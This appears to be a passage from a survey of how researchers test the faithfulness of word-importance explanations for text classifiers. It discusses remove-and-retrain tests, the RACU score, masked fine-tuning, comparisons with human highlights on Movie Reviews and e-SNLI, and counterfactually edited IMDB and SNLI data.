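An older remedy is to train new classifiers and leave the original unchanged. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed it for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR (remove and retrain). They blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photos fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while a new network trained on the blanked photos reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, and the first network failed mainly because the input was unfamiliar.

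Madsen and colleagues adapted the procedure to text:

1. Train a classifier and compute importance scores for every text in the training and test sets.
2. Mask the top 10% of the words in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on, and do the same with randomly chosen words.

The test masks words instead of cutting them out because the length of a text can itself be a clue. If masking the words ranked most important lowers the new classifiers' performance more than masking random words does, the explanation method is to some degree faithful.

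If deleting the words ranked as important doesn't lower performance more than deleting random words, the result is ambiguous, because different words in a text can carry the same information. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier might rely on "great" alone, and a faithful explanation would then rank "great" first. But a classifier retrained without "great" learns to use "liked", and performance hardly falls. An unfaithful explanation that picked "movie" would produce the same result. Hooker and colleagues were aware of this problem and hoped that a sharp drop in performance when more words were removed would reveal it.

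Madsen and colleagues' solution, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the importance scores after every round. Once "great" is masked and the new classifier relies on "liked", a faithful method should rank "liked" first, and the next round masks it too. Masking one word per round would be ideal, but every round requires retraining the classifier, so they mask another 10% of the words each time.

This gives one curve of performance for the explanation method and one for random masking. To reduce the two curves to a single number, Madsen and colleagues divide the area between them by the largest area possible:

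RACU = Σᵢ ½(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)[(bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)] / Σᵢ ½(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)[(bᵢ − f) + (bᵢ₊₁ − f)]

Here rᵢ is the share of words masked in round i, pᵢ is the performance when those words are selected using the explanation, bᵢ is the performance when they are selected at random, and f is the floor, the performance with every word masked. RACU stands for relative area between curves.

For example, suppose random masking gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 50% when 0%, 50% and 100% of the words are masked, and masking the words the explanation ranks as most important gives 90%, 60% and 50%. The area between the two curves is 10 and the area between the random curve and the 50% floor is 25, so the score is 40%. A score of zero means the explanation is no better than chance, and a negative score means it is worse.

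### Scores on IMDB and SNLI

Madsen and colleagues tested the recurrent network from the dispute over attention and RoBERTa, training each five times per condition. These are the RACU scores in percent:

| Method | IMDB, recurrent network | IMDB, RoBERTa | SNLI, recurrent network | SNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 29.8 | Not tested | 36.5 | Not tested |
| Gradient | 3.1 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 50.7 |
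| Input times gradient | 28.4 | 16.9 | −10.7 | 41.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 | −13.9 | 56.7 |

Integrated gradients have the highest score in three of the four columns and the lowest in the other. On IMDB, their scores are similar for both models (32.5 and 35.1). On SNLI, they are the best method tested for RoBERTa but worse than chance for the recurrent network. The plain gradient is close to useless for the recurrent network on IMDB but respectable for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so researchers can't recommend one method in general and have to test a method again for each new combination.

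Most of the gaps between these scores are too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for integrated gradients on SNLI runs from about −19 to −9 for the recurrent network and from about 56 to 58 for RoBERTa. But the step size also affects the ranking. The first round of the main test masks about 18 words in an average IMDB review. In a supplementary test, Madsen and colleagues masked one word at a time, up to ten words. Integrated gradients were the worst method in that test for the recurrent network on IMDB, although they have the best score in the table. Madsen and colleagues say the supplementary test supports the same general conclusions. It does support the conclusion that results depend on the model and task, but not the same choice of method for someone who wants to show a reader the ten most important words.

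The SNLI scores have a high floor because Madsen and colleagues mask only the premise and leave the hypothesis visible. With the whole premise masked, RoBERTa still classifies 71% of the pairs correctly and the recurrent network 67%, about twice what guessing would give. On IMDB, masking the whole review lowers the F1 score to 33%, which is what a classifier gets by giving every review the same label.

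When a model's floor is high, masking the words an explanation picks can lower accuracy only a little. The recurrent network scores 78% on intact SNLI pairs, only 11 points above its floor, so its −13.9% for integrated gradients is an average difference from random masking of at most about 1.5 points. RoBERTa scores 91%, so its 56.7% could be a difference of as much as 11 points. The two models do differ, but the recurrent network's "worse than chance" result is a small effect.

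As in the experiments on attention, the scores cover only the premise words, so they cannot show whether a method finds a cue in the hypothesis.

### Masks that reveal the label

In Recursive ROAR, masking words sometimes improves the classifier, although removing information never should. This happens because the importance scores are computed for the correct label, so the choice of which words to mask can reveal that label.

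Suppose "bad" appears in 60 negative reviews and in 20 positive ones, in phrases like "not bad". Before masking, three quarters of the reviews containing "bad" are negative. An explanation method marks "bad" as important in the negative reviews, where it supports the label, and ranks it lower in the positive ones. After the important words are masked, "bad" remains only in the 20 positive reviews. A new classifier trained on the masked reviews will learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, which is correct for every review that still contains the word.

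The test deliberately uses scores for the correct label, because masking based on scores for the predicted label would sometimes improve performance by removing the words that had caused a mistake. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the same leak affects most tests of faithfulness but is harder to notice when a paper gives only a single number. Recomputing the scores helps somewhat, because a faithful method should mark the remaining "bad" as important in the next round.

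They also argue that the leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. Madsen and colleagues observed leakage for the recurrent network on SNLI when they ran ROAR without recomputing the scores. Their recursive version may have reduced the leakage without eliminating it, so the negative score of −13.9 in the table is not firm proof that integrated gradients ranked the words badly.

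### Retraining and the original model

Both teams acknowledge a more basic limitation of ROAR. Every point on the curve comes from newly trained classifiers, not from the one whose predictions need explaining. Madsen and colleagues say that the test can evaluate an architecture but not a specific trained model. A company that uses ROAR to check whether explanations of its own classifier are faithful learns only what to expect from classifiers of that type.

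Hooker and colleagues showed how much retraining can matter using artificial data, in which each example has 16 numbers and only four contain information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative numbers first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed these numbers without retraining the model, but when they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They count the result with retraining as a success for ROAR, since the ranking was completely wrong.

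The test without retraining was wrong about the data, but not necessarily about the model. The formula for the data adds the same random disturbance, in different proportions, to all 16 numbers, and the disturbance is roughly ten times as large as the signal. The least-squares model can estimate the disturbance from the 12 uninformative numbers and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore relies on the 12 uninformative numbers, and the quick drop without retraining correctly reflects this. Retraining hides this reliance because a new model can cancel the disturbance using whichever numbers remain.

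Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ranking can improve its ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. Their proof uses a tiny dataset with two features, in which the first always matches the label and the second is random. If a model relies on the second feature, an accurate explanation ranks that feature highest, so ROAR removes it. The first feature still predicts the label, so the explanation gets a bad score. A fixed rule that always removes the first feature gets a perfect score without any access to the model.

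The same could happen with SNLI. A list of words that often give away the label, applied to every hypothesis, might do well in a retraining test that masks those words. Because the list describes the dataset, it might do well even if the model being explained had learned to ignore them.

Song and colleagues also tested the problem on real images. They blurred the importance scores, which cannot add information about the model. One kind of blurring improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another in 76. The shape of the masks seems to explain this. On a dataset of bird photos, new networks reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were missing at random, but 28% when the missing half was a single rectangle. Scattered gaps leave enough of every part of the bird to recognize it. Masking whole sentences in a review might have a similar advantage over masking scattered words,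 but Song and colleagues tested only images.

### Training one classifier to handle masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the retraining. They train a single classifier to handle masked words and use it for both the predictions and the deletion test. Their method resembles that of Hase and colleagues, but the share of masked words varies more. In each training batch, they leave half of the texts intact and mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in each of the others.

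This *masked fine-tuning* didn't reduce performance on intact texts in any of 16 datasets. RoBERTa reached 95% on IMDB and 91% on SNLI, the same as with ordinary training in the Recursive ROAR experiments. But it needed more passes through the training data, up to about twice as many.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also checked whether masked texts are familiar to the classifier. They recorded its internal activations on a validation set with random masks, then tested whether the activations on texts masked by an explanation method fell outside the usual range. The activations almost always stayed within that range after masked fine-tuning, but often fell outside it after ordinary training. They acknowledge that such a test can detect unfamiliar input but cannot prove that input is familiar.

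This test does not retrain the classifier on the masked texts, so the classifier cannot learn that a surviving "bad" means *positive*. That may partly explain why explanation methods do better than they did under Recursive ROAR. On SST-2, the RACU of integrated gradients rose from 32.9% to 45.3%, and that of plain gradients from 26.1% to 40.4%. The two tests also used different classifiers, so the gains could come from a more accurate test or from models that are easier to explain.

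Methods that mask words did best, as expected for a classifier trained on masked text. Occlusion scored 54.9% when its word scores ignored whether a word counted for or against the label, and 171.3% when they kept the sign. Scores can exceed 100% because the floor is normally set at the level of guessing, which is where a classifier with no evidence should end up. With signed scores, a tester can remove the evidence for the correct label and keep the evidence against it, which pushes the classifier toward the wrong answer and below that floor.

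The test requires a classifier trained this way from the start, so it can't be used on one already in use. Long reviews also make some explanation methods very slow. On the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, occlusion took about 25 hours for the smaller RoBERTa model, compared with just over half an hour for gradients. A search for the most damaging order of masking took about an hour on SNLI but was not feasible on IMDB, because the time it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Since this test, too, masks only the premise in SNLI pairs, it has the same high floor.

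### An explainer trained on its own test

Researchers still use deletion without retraining to rank explanation methods on IMDB. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce importance scores without running the classifier when explaining a review. They compared it with eight other methods on ten measures of faithfulness, all based on removing or adding words. The table gives the average ranks of some of the nine methods on IMDB (1 is best).

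| Method | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Kernel SHAP | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Gradient | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 |

DeepFaith ranks first for both classifiers, but Guo and colleagues trained it using the same measures they used to score it. To make training examples, they ran the eight other methods on each review and threw out any explanation that fell in roughly the bottom fifth on any of the ten measures. They then trained DeepFaith to imitate the rest.

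The second way is more direct. Training removes random sets of words from a review and rewards DeepFaith when the sum of the scores in each set correlates with the change in the classifier's output. Four of the ten measures calculate the same kind of correlation. When Guo and colleagues left this reward out, DeepFaith's result on one of the four, faithfulness correlation, fell from 0.162 to 0.058 for the IMDB transformer.

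The training and test examples were separate, so DeepFaith had not simply memorized the answers. Its first-place ranking shows that a network can learn to do well on these measures for new reviews. But like the success of random search on SNLI, the ranking is not independent evidence that the explanations are faithful. A fairer comparison would include a test that played no part in the training, such as a planted cue.

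Guo and colleagues defend the approach with a theorem. They argue that any way of scoring words that is optimal for the correlation between summed scores and changes in output is also optimal for the other measures. In the proof, the optimal scores must rank all sets of words correctly, so that a set with a higher sum never has a smaller effect. Such scores do not always exist. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 0.8 probability of *positive*, "bad" alone 0.1, and an empty text 0.5. Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.7, but removing both words lowers it by only 0.3. The correct ranking therefore requires a smaller sum for both words than for "not" alone, which is impossible because DeepFaith's scores run from 0 to 1.

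The measures also disagree on real reviews. For the recurrent network, LIME and Kernel SHAP are the two worst methods when Guo and colleagues delete words starting with the most important, but the two best when they add words to an empty text in the same order. Guo and colleagues allowed both methods only ten altered copies of each review, though LIME normally uses thousands and the reviews had up to 500 tokens. Ten copies are too few to separate the effects of hundreds of words, so LIME's last place is weak evidence against it.

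## Comparing explanations with words that people highlighted

In a deletion test, the classifier may respond unpredictably to texts with missing words. Comparing an explanation with the words that people highlighted avoids this problem, because the classifier only gets the original text. But the comparison measures how plausible the explanation is to people, not how faithful it is to the classifier.

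IMDB has no human highlights, so researchers use Movie Reviews for sentiment. For sentence pairs, they use e-SNLI. Both sets of highlights were collected for other purposes, and some of the annotation rules cause problems when researchers use the highlights to judge explanations.

### Highlights in 1,800 movie reviews

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to train classifiers on fewer labeled texts. A classifier normally has to learn from the labels alone which of the hundreds of words in a review account for its label, and highlights mark some of those words. One of the three authors, who knew the label of each review, highlighted words in 1,800 of the 2,000 reviews.

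The guidelines asked annotators to mark the most important phrases "that would tell someone to see the movie", or not to see it if the review was negative. Annotators did "not need to go out of [their] way to mark everything" and could skim plot summaries. The author marked about 8.6 passages per review.

Zaidan and colleagues also compared how four people, two of the authors and two paid students, highlighted a smaller set of reviews. The least thorough marked 5.0 passages per review and the most thorough 11.4. Two passages counted as a match if they shared any words. By this lenient standard, the most thorough annotator had marked 80% of the least thorough annotator's passages, but the least thorough had marked only 40% of the most thorough annotator's. People seem to agree on the strongest evidence but differ in how much else they mark.

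Annotators sometimes disagreed about which label a passage supported. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call the review positive, while another marked part of the same passage as a reason to call the review negative.

### The rules for e-SNLI

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid about 6,300 Mechanical Turk workers to explain SNLI labels in writing. Highlighting was a preliminary step to improve the explanations. Workers received both sentences and the label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then had to use at least half of those words in their explanation. The dataset has one set of highlights for each training pair and three for each development and test pair.

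The rules depended on the label:

| Label | Words that workers could or had to highlight |
|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only |

Camburu and colleagues introduced the rule for neutral pairs to keep workers from confusing the premise with the hypothesis, so the highlights for these pairs leave out the premise's half of the comparison. In one premise, a child laughs in a swing while a woman stands behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing". The worker explained that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". This explanation depends on all four words, but under the rule the worker could highlight only "daughter" and "mother".

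Suppose a classifier compares the sentences exactly as the worker did, and a faithful explanation picks all four words. If the worker highlighted only "daughter" and "mother", half of the explanation counts as wrong. Another classifier might ignore the premise and rely on an annotation artifact, answering neutral because it associates "daughter" and "mother" with neutral hypotheses. A faithful explanation of that classifier picks only those two words and gets a perfect score.

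Entailment pairs have a similar problem. Camburu and colleagues encouraged workers to focus on the less obvious parts and skip words that appear in both sentences. But a repeated word is often a sensible reason for a classifier to answer entailment, and an explanation that picks that word gets a lower score.

### How ERASER measures overlap

DeYoung and colleagues put both datasets into a common format for ERASER and proposed three measures of agreement with human highlights.

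- Token F1 combines precision P, the share of the explanation's words that people highlighted, with recall R, the share of the highlighted words that the explanation includes. The formula is 2PR/(P + R).
- Intersection over union (IOU) compares whole passages. It divides the number of words two passages share by the number of words in either one. A passage counts as a match if its IOU with a human passage is above 0.5, and an F1 score summarizes the matches.
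- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is for methods that score every word. It summarizes precision and recall over all possible cutoffs, and equals 1 if every highlighted word ranks above all the others.

In the swing example, the four-word explanation has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its token F1 is 0.67.

IOU heavily penalizes short explanations. If a person highlights "the romance was enchanting" and the explanation picks only "enchanting", the token F1 is 0.4, but the IOU is 0.25, which is too low to count as a match. This matters more on Movie Reviews than on e-SNLI, because the highlighted passages in the training sets average 7.7 tokens in Movie Reviews and 1.8 in e-SNLI.

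All three measures also depend on whether the highlights are complete. Highlights are *sufficient* if they support the label on their own, and *complete* if they include all the evidence for it. An explanation loses precision if it picks real evidence that the annotator skipped. On Movie Reviews, the original highlights cover about 7.5% of the text and exhaustive ones about 19%. An explanation identical to the exhaustive highlights would therefore have a precision of about 0.4 against highlights as sparse as the original ones. DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers to mark all the evidence in the 200 test reviews, which took about five minutes per review.

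The reported human agreement, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.71 on Movie Reviews and 0.74 on e-SNLI. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both figures are probably too high, because they measure each annotator's agreement with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own vote.

Movie Reviews had only two annotators, so a majority presumably meant that both had marked the word. The average recall of 0.99 and precision of 0.69 fit this reading. Each annotator had marked nearly every word that both had marked, but the other had left out about three in ten of the words each one marked, although both were supposed to mark all the evidence.

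### Baseline scores

DeYoung and colleagues first tested models in which one part selects words or sentences and a second part predicts the label. They treat the selections as faithful because the second part receives only the selected text.

| Model | Movie Reviews: label F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 | e-SNLI: label F1 | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts trained together, labels only | 0.920 | 0.322 | 0.012 | 0.903 | 0.379 | 0.261 |
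| Parts trained together, labels and highlights | 0.914 | 0.285 | 0.124 | 0.917 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Two BERT models trained separately | 0.860 | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.733 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

The model in the first row classified reviews best, but almost none of the passages it selected matched one that people had highlighted. On e-SNLI, the model that agreed most with people was the worst at predicting the label. Agreement with people is therefore a poor guide to how well a selection works for the model.

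Other methods scored every word for a classifier that used the whole text. These are their AUPRC values:

| Method | Movie Reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.395 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.416 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.513 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.357 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on both datasets when DeYoung and colleagues deleted words. It also agreed best with the human highlights on e-SNLI, but on Movie Reviews it agreed with them barely better than random scores did. Someone choosing a method for reviews would pick attention if they judged by human highlights and LIME if they judged by deletion.

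The e-SNLI classifier's F1 score of 0.96 is suspiciously high, since RoBERTa reaches about 91% accuracy on SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues stored the two sentences of each pair as separate documents, yet they list only 16,299 documents for 9,807 test pairs, or about five for every three pairs. This ratio would result if neutral pairs, a third of the data, had lost their premises because workers could not highlight anything in the premises. A classifier could then recognize a neutral pair by its missing premise. If this happened, the e-SNLI scores are for a classifier whose task was easier than the real one.

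### Five properties of an explanation

Atanasova and colleagues compared more methods and more kinds of classifier. They used BERT, an LSTM (a recurrent network), and a CNN (a convolutional network, which applies pattern detectors to short windows of words). They trained each kind five times from different random starting values.

The study tested LIME, occlusion, Shapley sampling and three gradient methods: plain gradients, input times gradient, and *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through certain parts of the network. Each gradient method produces many numbers per word, which the study combined in two ways, by taking their average and by taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). The choice can matter a lot. For example, values of +3 and −3 average to zero, which makes the word look irrelevant, but their L2 norm is about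 4.2.

Atanasova and colleagues measured five properties:

- *Agreement with human highlights* is the mean average precision, a close relative of AUPRC.
- *Faithfulness* is measured by masking the top 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words and computing the area under the curve of the classifier's performance. A lower area is better, because performance should fall quickly.
- *Confidence indication* is how accurately a simple regression can predict the classifier's confidence from the importance scores.
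- *Rationale consistency* is whether two networks of the same kind get similar explanations for a text when their internal activations on it are similar.
- *Dataset consistency* is whether two texts get similar explanations when they produce similar activations in the same network.

These are some of the results for BERT on the first two properties:

| Method | e-SNLI: agreement | Deletion area | Movie Reviews: agreement | Deletion area |
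|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 56.05 | 0.079 | 49.26 |
| Gradient, average | 0.614 | 37.98 | 0.187 | 49.32 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.615 | 38.01 | 0.188 | 49.05 |
| Input times gradient, average | 0.356 | 56.98 | 0.118 | 64.47 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.624 | 37.05 | 0.193 | 50.22 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.14 | 0.127 | 59.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.24 | 0.091 | 69.00 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 56.05 | 0.168 | 65.84 |

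On e-SNLI, plain gradients are far better than random scores on both properties. On Movie Reviews, they match the words people highlighted more than twice as well as random scores do, but their deletion area is practically the same (49.32 against 49.26). The difference is noise, since the area for gradients had a standard deviation of about 9 across the five BERT models. That much variation could also hide a moderate advantage.

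On Movie Reviews, Shapley sampling agreed with people about twice as well as random scores did, yet masking its top words reduced BERT's performance less than masking random words. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that agreement and faithfulness are separate properties, and that researchers should not use agreement to estimate faithfulness.

On e-SNLI, random scores and Shapley sampling have the same area and the same standard deviation, 0.71, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Even if it is, gradients would still be well ahead of occlusion. Atanasova and colleagues also trained BERT as a classifier without including masked texts, which is a common weakness of deletion tests. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later found that occlusion was among the best methods for a classifier whose training included such texts.

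Atanasova and colleagues also report that most methods were more faithful for the CNN than for the other networks. But the deletion area depends on how well a classifier performs on intact text. On e-SNLI, the CNN's F1 score before masking was 0.77 and BERT's was 0.89, so the CNN would have a smaller area even if masking reduced both scores by the same proportion.

On the other properties, Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion best indicated a classifier's confidence, as expected, since they measure changes in its output. The consistency results are harder to trust. Random scores should have a rationale consistency of about zero, but theirs was 0.43 for the CNN on Movie Reviews. Atanasova and colleagues favor gradient methods, partly because they need little computation. For BERT on Movie Reviews, Shapley sampling needed about 4,500 times as much computation as plain gradients.

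### Matching people without explaining the model

A classifier can predict the correct label from words that no person would highlight, such as "martial" in a positive review or "sleeping" alone in a contradiction. A faithful explanation then gets a low score for agreement with the human highlights. Word scores that contain no information about what a classifier has learned can also match the highlights fairly well.

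Atanasova and colleagues applied their methods to untrained networks with random weights. For the LSTM on e-SNLI, gradient scores had an agreement of 0.50 after training and 0.41 before it, compared with 0.30 for random scores. On Movie Reviews, the figures were 0.108 after training and 0.106 before, compared with 0.079 for random scores. So on reviews, gradient scores had nearly all of their advantage over random scores before the network had learned anything about sentiment. Perhaps the untrained network responds more strongly to words in certain positions, and people happen to highlight more words there.

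In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2021) trained an LSTM with attention on e-SNLI and compared its attention weights with the human highlights for entailment pairs in the test set. They also wrote a simple rule that doesn't use the trained classifier. It ignores function words and scores every other word by how similar its embedding is to those in the other sentence.

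The rule's scores correlated at 0.52 with the human highlights, and the attention weights were only loosely related to them. When Nguyen and colleagues treated the words that the rule scored above 0.7 as the correct answer, the human highlights scored 0.65 and the attention weights 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Much of the attention went to articles and punctuation, so the rule gained an advantage just by leaving them out.

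The rule would be a more convincing explanation than attention, but it cannot be faithful, because it would give the same scores for any classifier. The poor match also does not show that attention was unfaithful. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the classifier relies on SNLI's artifacts, attention that reflects this reliance should look implausible to people.

Reviews that mix praise and criticism cause a further mismatch. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) quotes a negative review in which four consecutive sentences praise the actors and a subplot before the next one begins "but the film ultimately fails". The annotator highlighted only part of the last sentence in this extract. A classifier may well use the praise too, as evidence against its final answer. The L2 norm is never negative, so it cannot separate evidence for a label from evidence against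 it, and words of praise with high scores would count as errors.

### Problems with the annotations

Even as a measure of plausibility, agreement depends on the quality of the highlights. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) review 65 datasets of human explanations and argue that highlighting cannot justify a neutral label in e-SNLI. In one of their examples, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis is that he is running on the sidewalk. Someone who sees only the highlighted words of the hypothesis cannot tell that the premise doesn't establish whether he is running. They recommend against using highlights that are not sufficient.

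Wiegreffe and Marasović also dispute ERASER's description of e-SNLI highlights as more or less complete. Camburu and colleagues accepted an explanation of a neutral or contradictory pair if it gave at least one reason. Incomplete highlights can still be valid. If a review contains "great" twice, marking one of them is enough to justify the label. But a method designed to find all the evidence will mark both, and the second will be counted as an error. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that researchers should test such methods only on complete highlights.

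Missing some of the highlighted words matters more on e-SNLI than on Movie Reviews. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) removed more and more words from the human highlights and measured whether the rest were still sufficient for a classifier. Sufficiency fell quickly on e-SNLI and slowly on Movie Reviews, where the highlights contain a lot of repeated or irrelevant material. An explanation that misses half of the highlighted words may therefore still contain enough evidence for a review, but probably not for a sentence pair.

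The wording of the instructions can also change which method agrees most with people's highlights. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) had workers highlight 100 short movie-review sentences from SST-2 under seven sets of instructions, and compared the highlights with explanations of a BERT classifier. The last two columns give the kappa between each method and the closest of three annotators.

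| Instructions | Share of words highlighted | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mark words whose removal would make you less confident | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Mark parts that support the sentiment, with examples of long passages | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Integrated gradients match the highlighted words better than plain gradients do under the second set of instructions and worse under the other two, although the classifier and its explanations are the same under all three. Workers also agreed with each other most under the second set, which gives them a definite test to apply to each word.

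The choice of workers also affected the highlights. On a second dataset of commonsense questions, workers with approval rates above 80% highlighted nothing in about 17% of their annotations, even though Chiang and Lee had warned in the instructions that they would reject such work. This fell to 1.7% for workers with rates above 95%, but some of them marked only the first word or chose words apparently at random. Chiang and Lee did not test e-SNLI or Movie Reviews, but they note that ERASER lacks detailed instructions for its new Movie Reviews highlights and that there is no information about how Camburu and colleagues selected their workers.

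### What highlights are good for

Highlights work well for their original purpose, training more accurate classifiers. Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each training review with one highlighted passage removed, and required a linear classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. For a positive review x and a copy v, the classifier's weights w had to satisfy w · x − w · v ≥ μ, where μ is a chosen margin, with some violations allowed at a penalty. Accuracy on 200 test reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, about a third fewer errors. Highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for most annotators. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) continued this work in *Modeling Annotators* with a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight.

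People can also label a review correctly from its highlights alone. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), workers saw only the highlighted parts of 100 movie reviews and labeled 99% of them correctly. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, who had the full text, labeled between 92% and 97% correctly. The reviews and workers were different, but highlights might be easier to label than whole reviews because annotators marked only evidence for the correct label, so readers never have to weigh praise against criticism. A method that selects words without access to the correct label has a harder task.

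Finally, highlights can help test a classifier when its explanations are already known to be faithful. A poor match normally means either that the explanation is bad or that the classifier has odd reasons for its prediction, and a faithful explanation rules out the first. Glockner and colleagues built a model that makes a prediction from each sentence separately and uses only the most confident prediction, so the sentence behind each answer is known. On Movie Reviews, the model trained only on labels was right 61% of the time, but it was both right and using a sentence that overlapped with a human highlight only 37% of the time. Training on highlights as well raised these figures to 86% and 81%. The test still cannot show which words in the sentence the model used.

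## Edited texts and planted cues

Each IMDB review and SNLI pair has a label but no recorded reason for it, and the reasons people highlight may not be the classifier's. Researchers can rewrite a text just enough to change its label, so the reason for the change lies in the rewritten words. They can also plant a cue in the training data, so that they know what the classifier relies on.

### Rewriting texts to change the label

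Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to edit texts instead of labeling them. Workers given a movie review had to revise it so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One review mentioned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8.

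The finished set has 2,440 reviews, each with one edited version: 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Kaushik and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the reviews to keep the work manageable. They took all the reviews from IMDB's training half, including the 488 for testing. Anyone who trains a classifier on that whole half and then tests it on the 488 is therefore testing it on its own training data.

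Two workers edited each review, and they often changed different parts. Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions that both workers changed by the number that at least one of them changed. The result was 42% for reviews of up to 50 tokens, 16% for the longest reviews, and 25.5% overall. So any of several small edits can usually reverse a review's sentiment, and an explanation that misses one worker's changes may match the other's.

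For SNLI, workers edited one sentence of a pair and left the other unchanged. With the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", a worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Another worker replaced "woman" with "person" in the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair", so the hypothesis that there is an elderly woman in the crowd went from entailment to neutral. This edit shows what is missing from the premise, which the e-SNLI highlights for neutral pairs cannot do.

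Each SNLI pair has four edited versions, because workers changed one sentence at a time to fit each of the two other labels. Other workers checked the new labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), which uses both datasets for training, reports 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones.

### How classifiers did on the edited texts

These are some of the accuracies on the 488 test reviews, in percent:

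| Classifier | Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| Linear | 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 |
| Linear | Both | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| LSTM | 1,707 original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| LSTM | Both | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 1,707 original | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| BERT | Both | 88.5 | 95.1 |

A linear classifier trained on original reviews is no more accurate than guessing on the edited ones. It adds up word weights, so the words that workers didn't change must contribute a large part of its score. Kaushik and colleagues found "romantic" among the words with high positive weights and "horror" among those with negative ones. Workers had no reason to change either word when they reversed a review's opinion. When the training data include both versions of each review, such a word occurs equally often with both labels, and its weight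 shrinks.

Like the SNLI hypotheses, the edited reviews come from paid workers who had to fit the text to a given label, and this left patterns in the reviews. A linear classifier trained and tested on edited reviews reaches 91%, compared with 80% for one trained and tested on originals, so the edited reviews are easier to classify by vocabulary. Workers who made reviews positive often inserted words such as "great", "best" and "amazing". BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time.

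On SNLI, a BERT model trained on the full dataset scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with edited hypotheses and 54.3% on pairs with edited premises. The score of a hypothesis-only LSTM fell from 69.0% on the original pairs to 15.4% on pairs with edited premises, far below chance.

That last figure follows from the design. Each hypothesis comes with two edited premises, one for each of the other labels. A classifier that ignores the premise gives all three pairs the same answer, which is right for exactly one edited pair if it was wrong for the original, and for neither if it was right. Its expected accuracy on the edited pairs is half of its 31% error rate on the original pairs, or 15.5%. BERT's 54.3% is much higher, so it often uses the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger found for RoBERTa. BERT's drop from 90.4% may come from reliance on the hypothesis or from harder sentences.

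### Edits by experts

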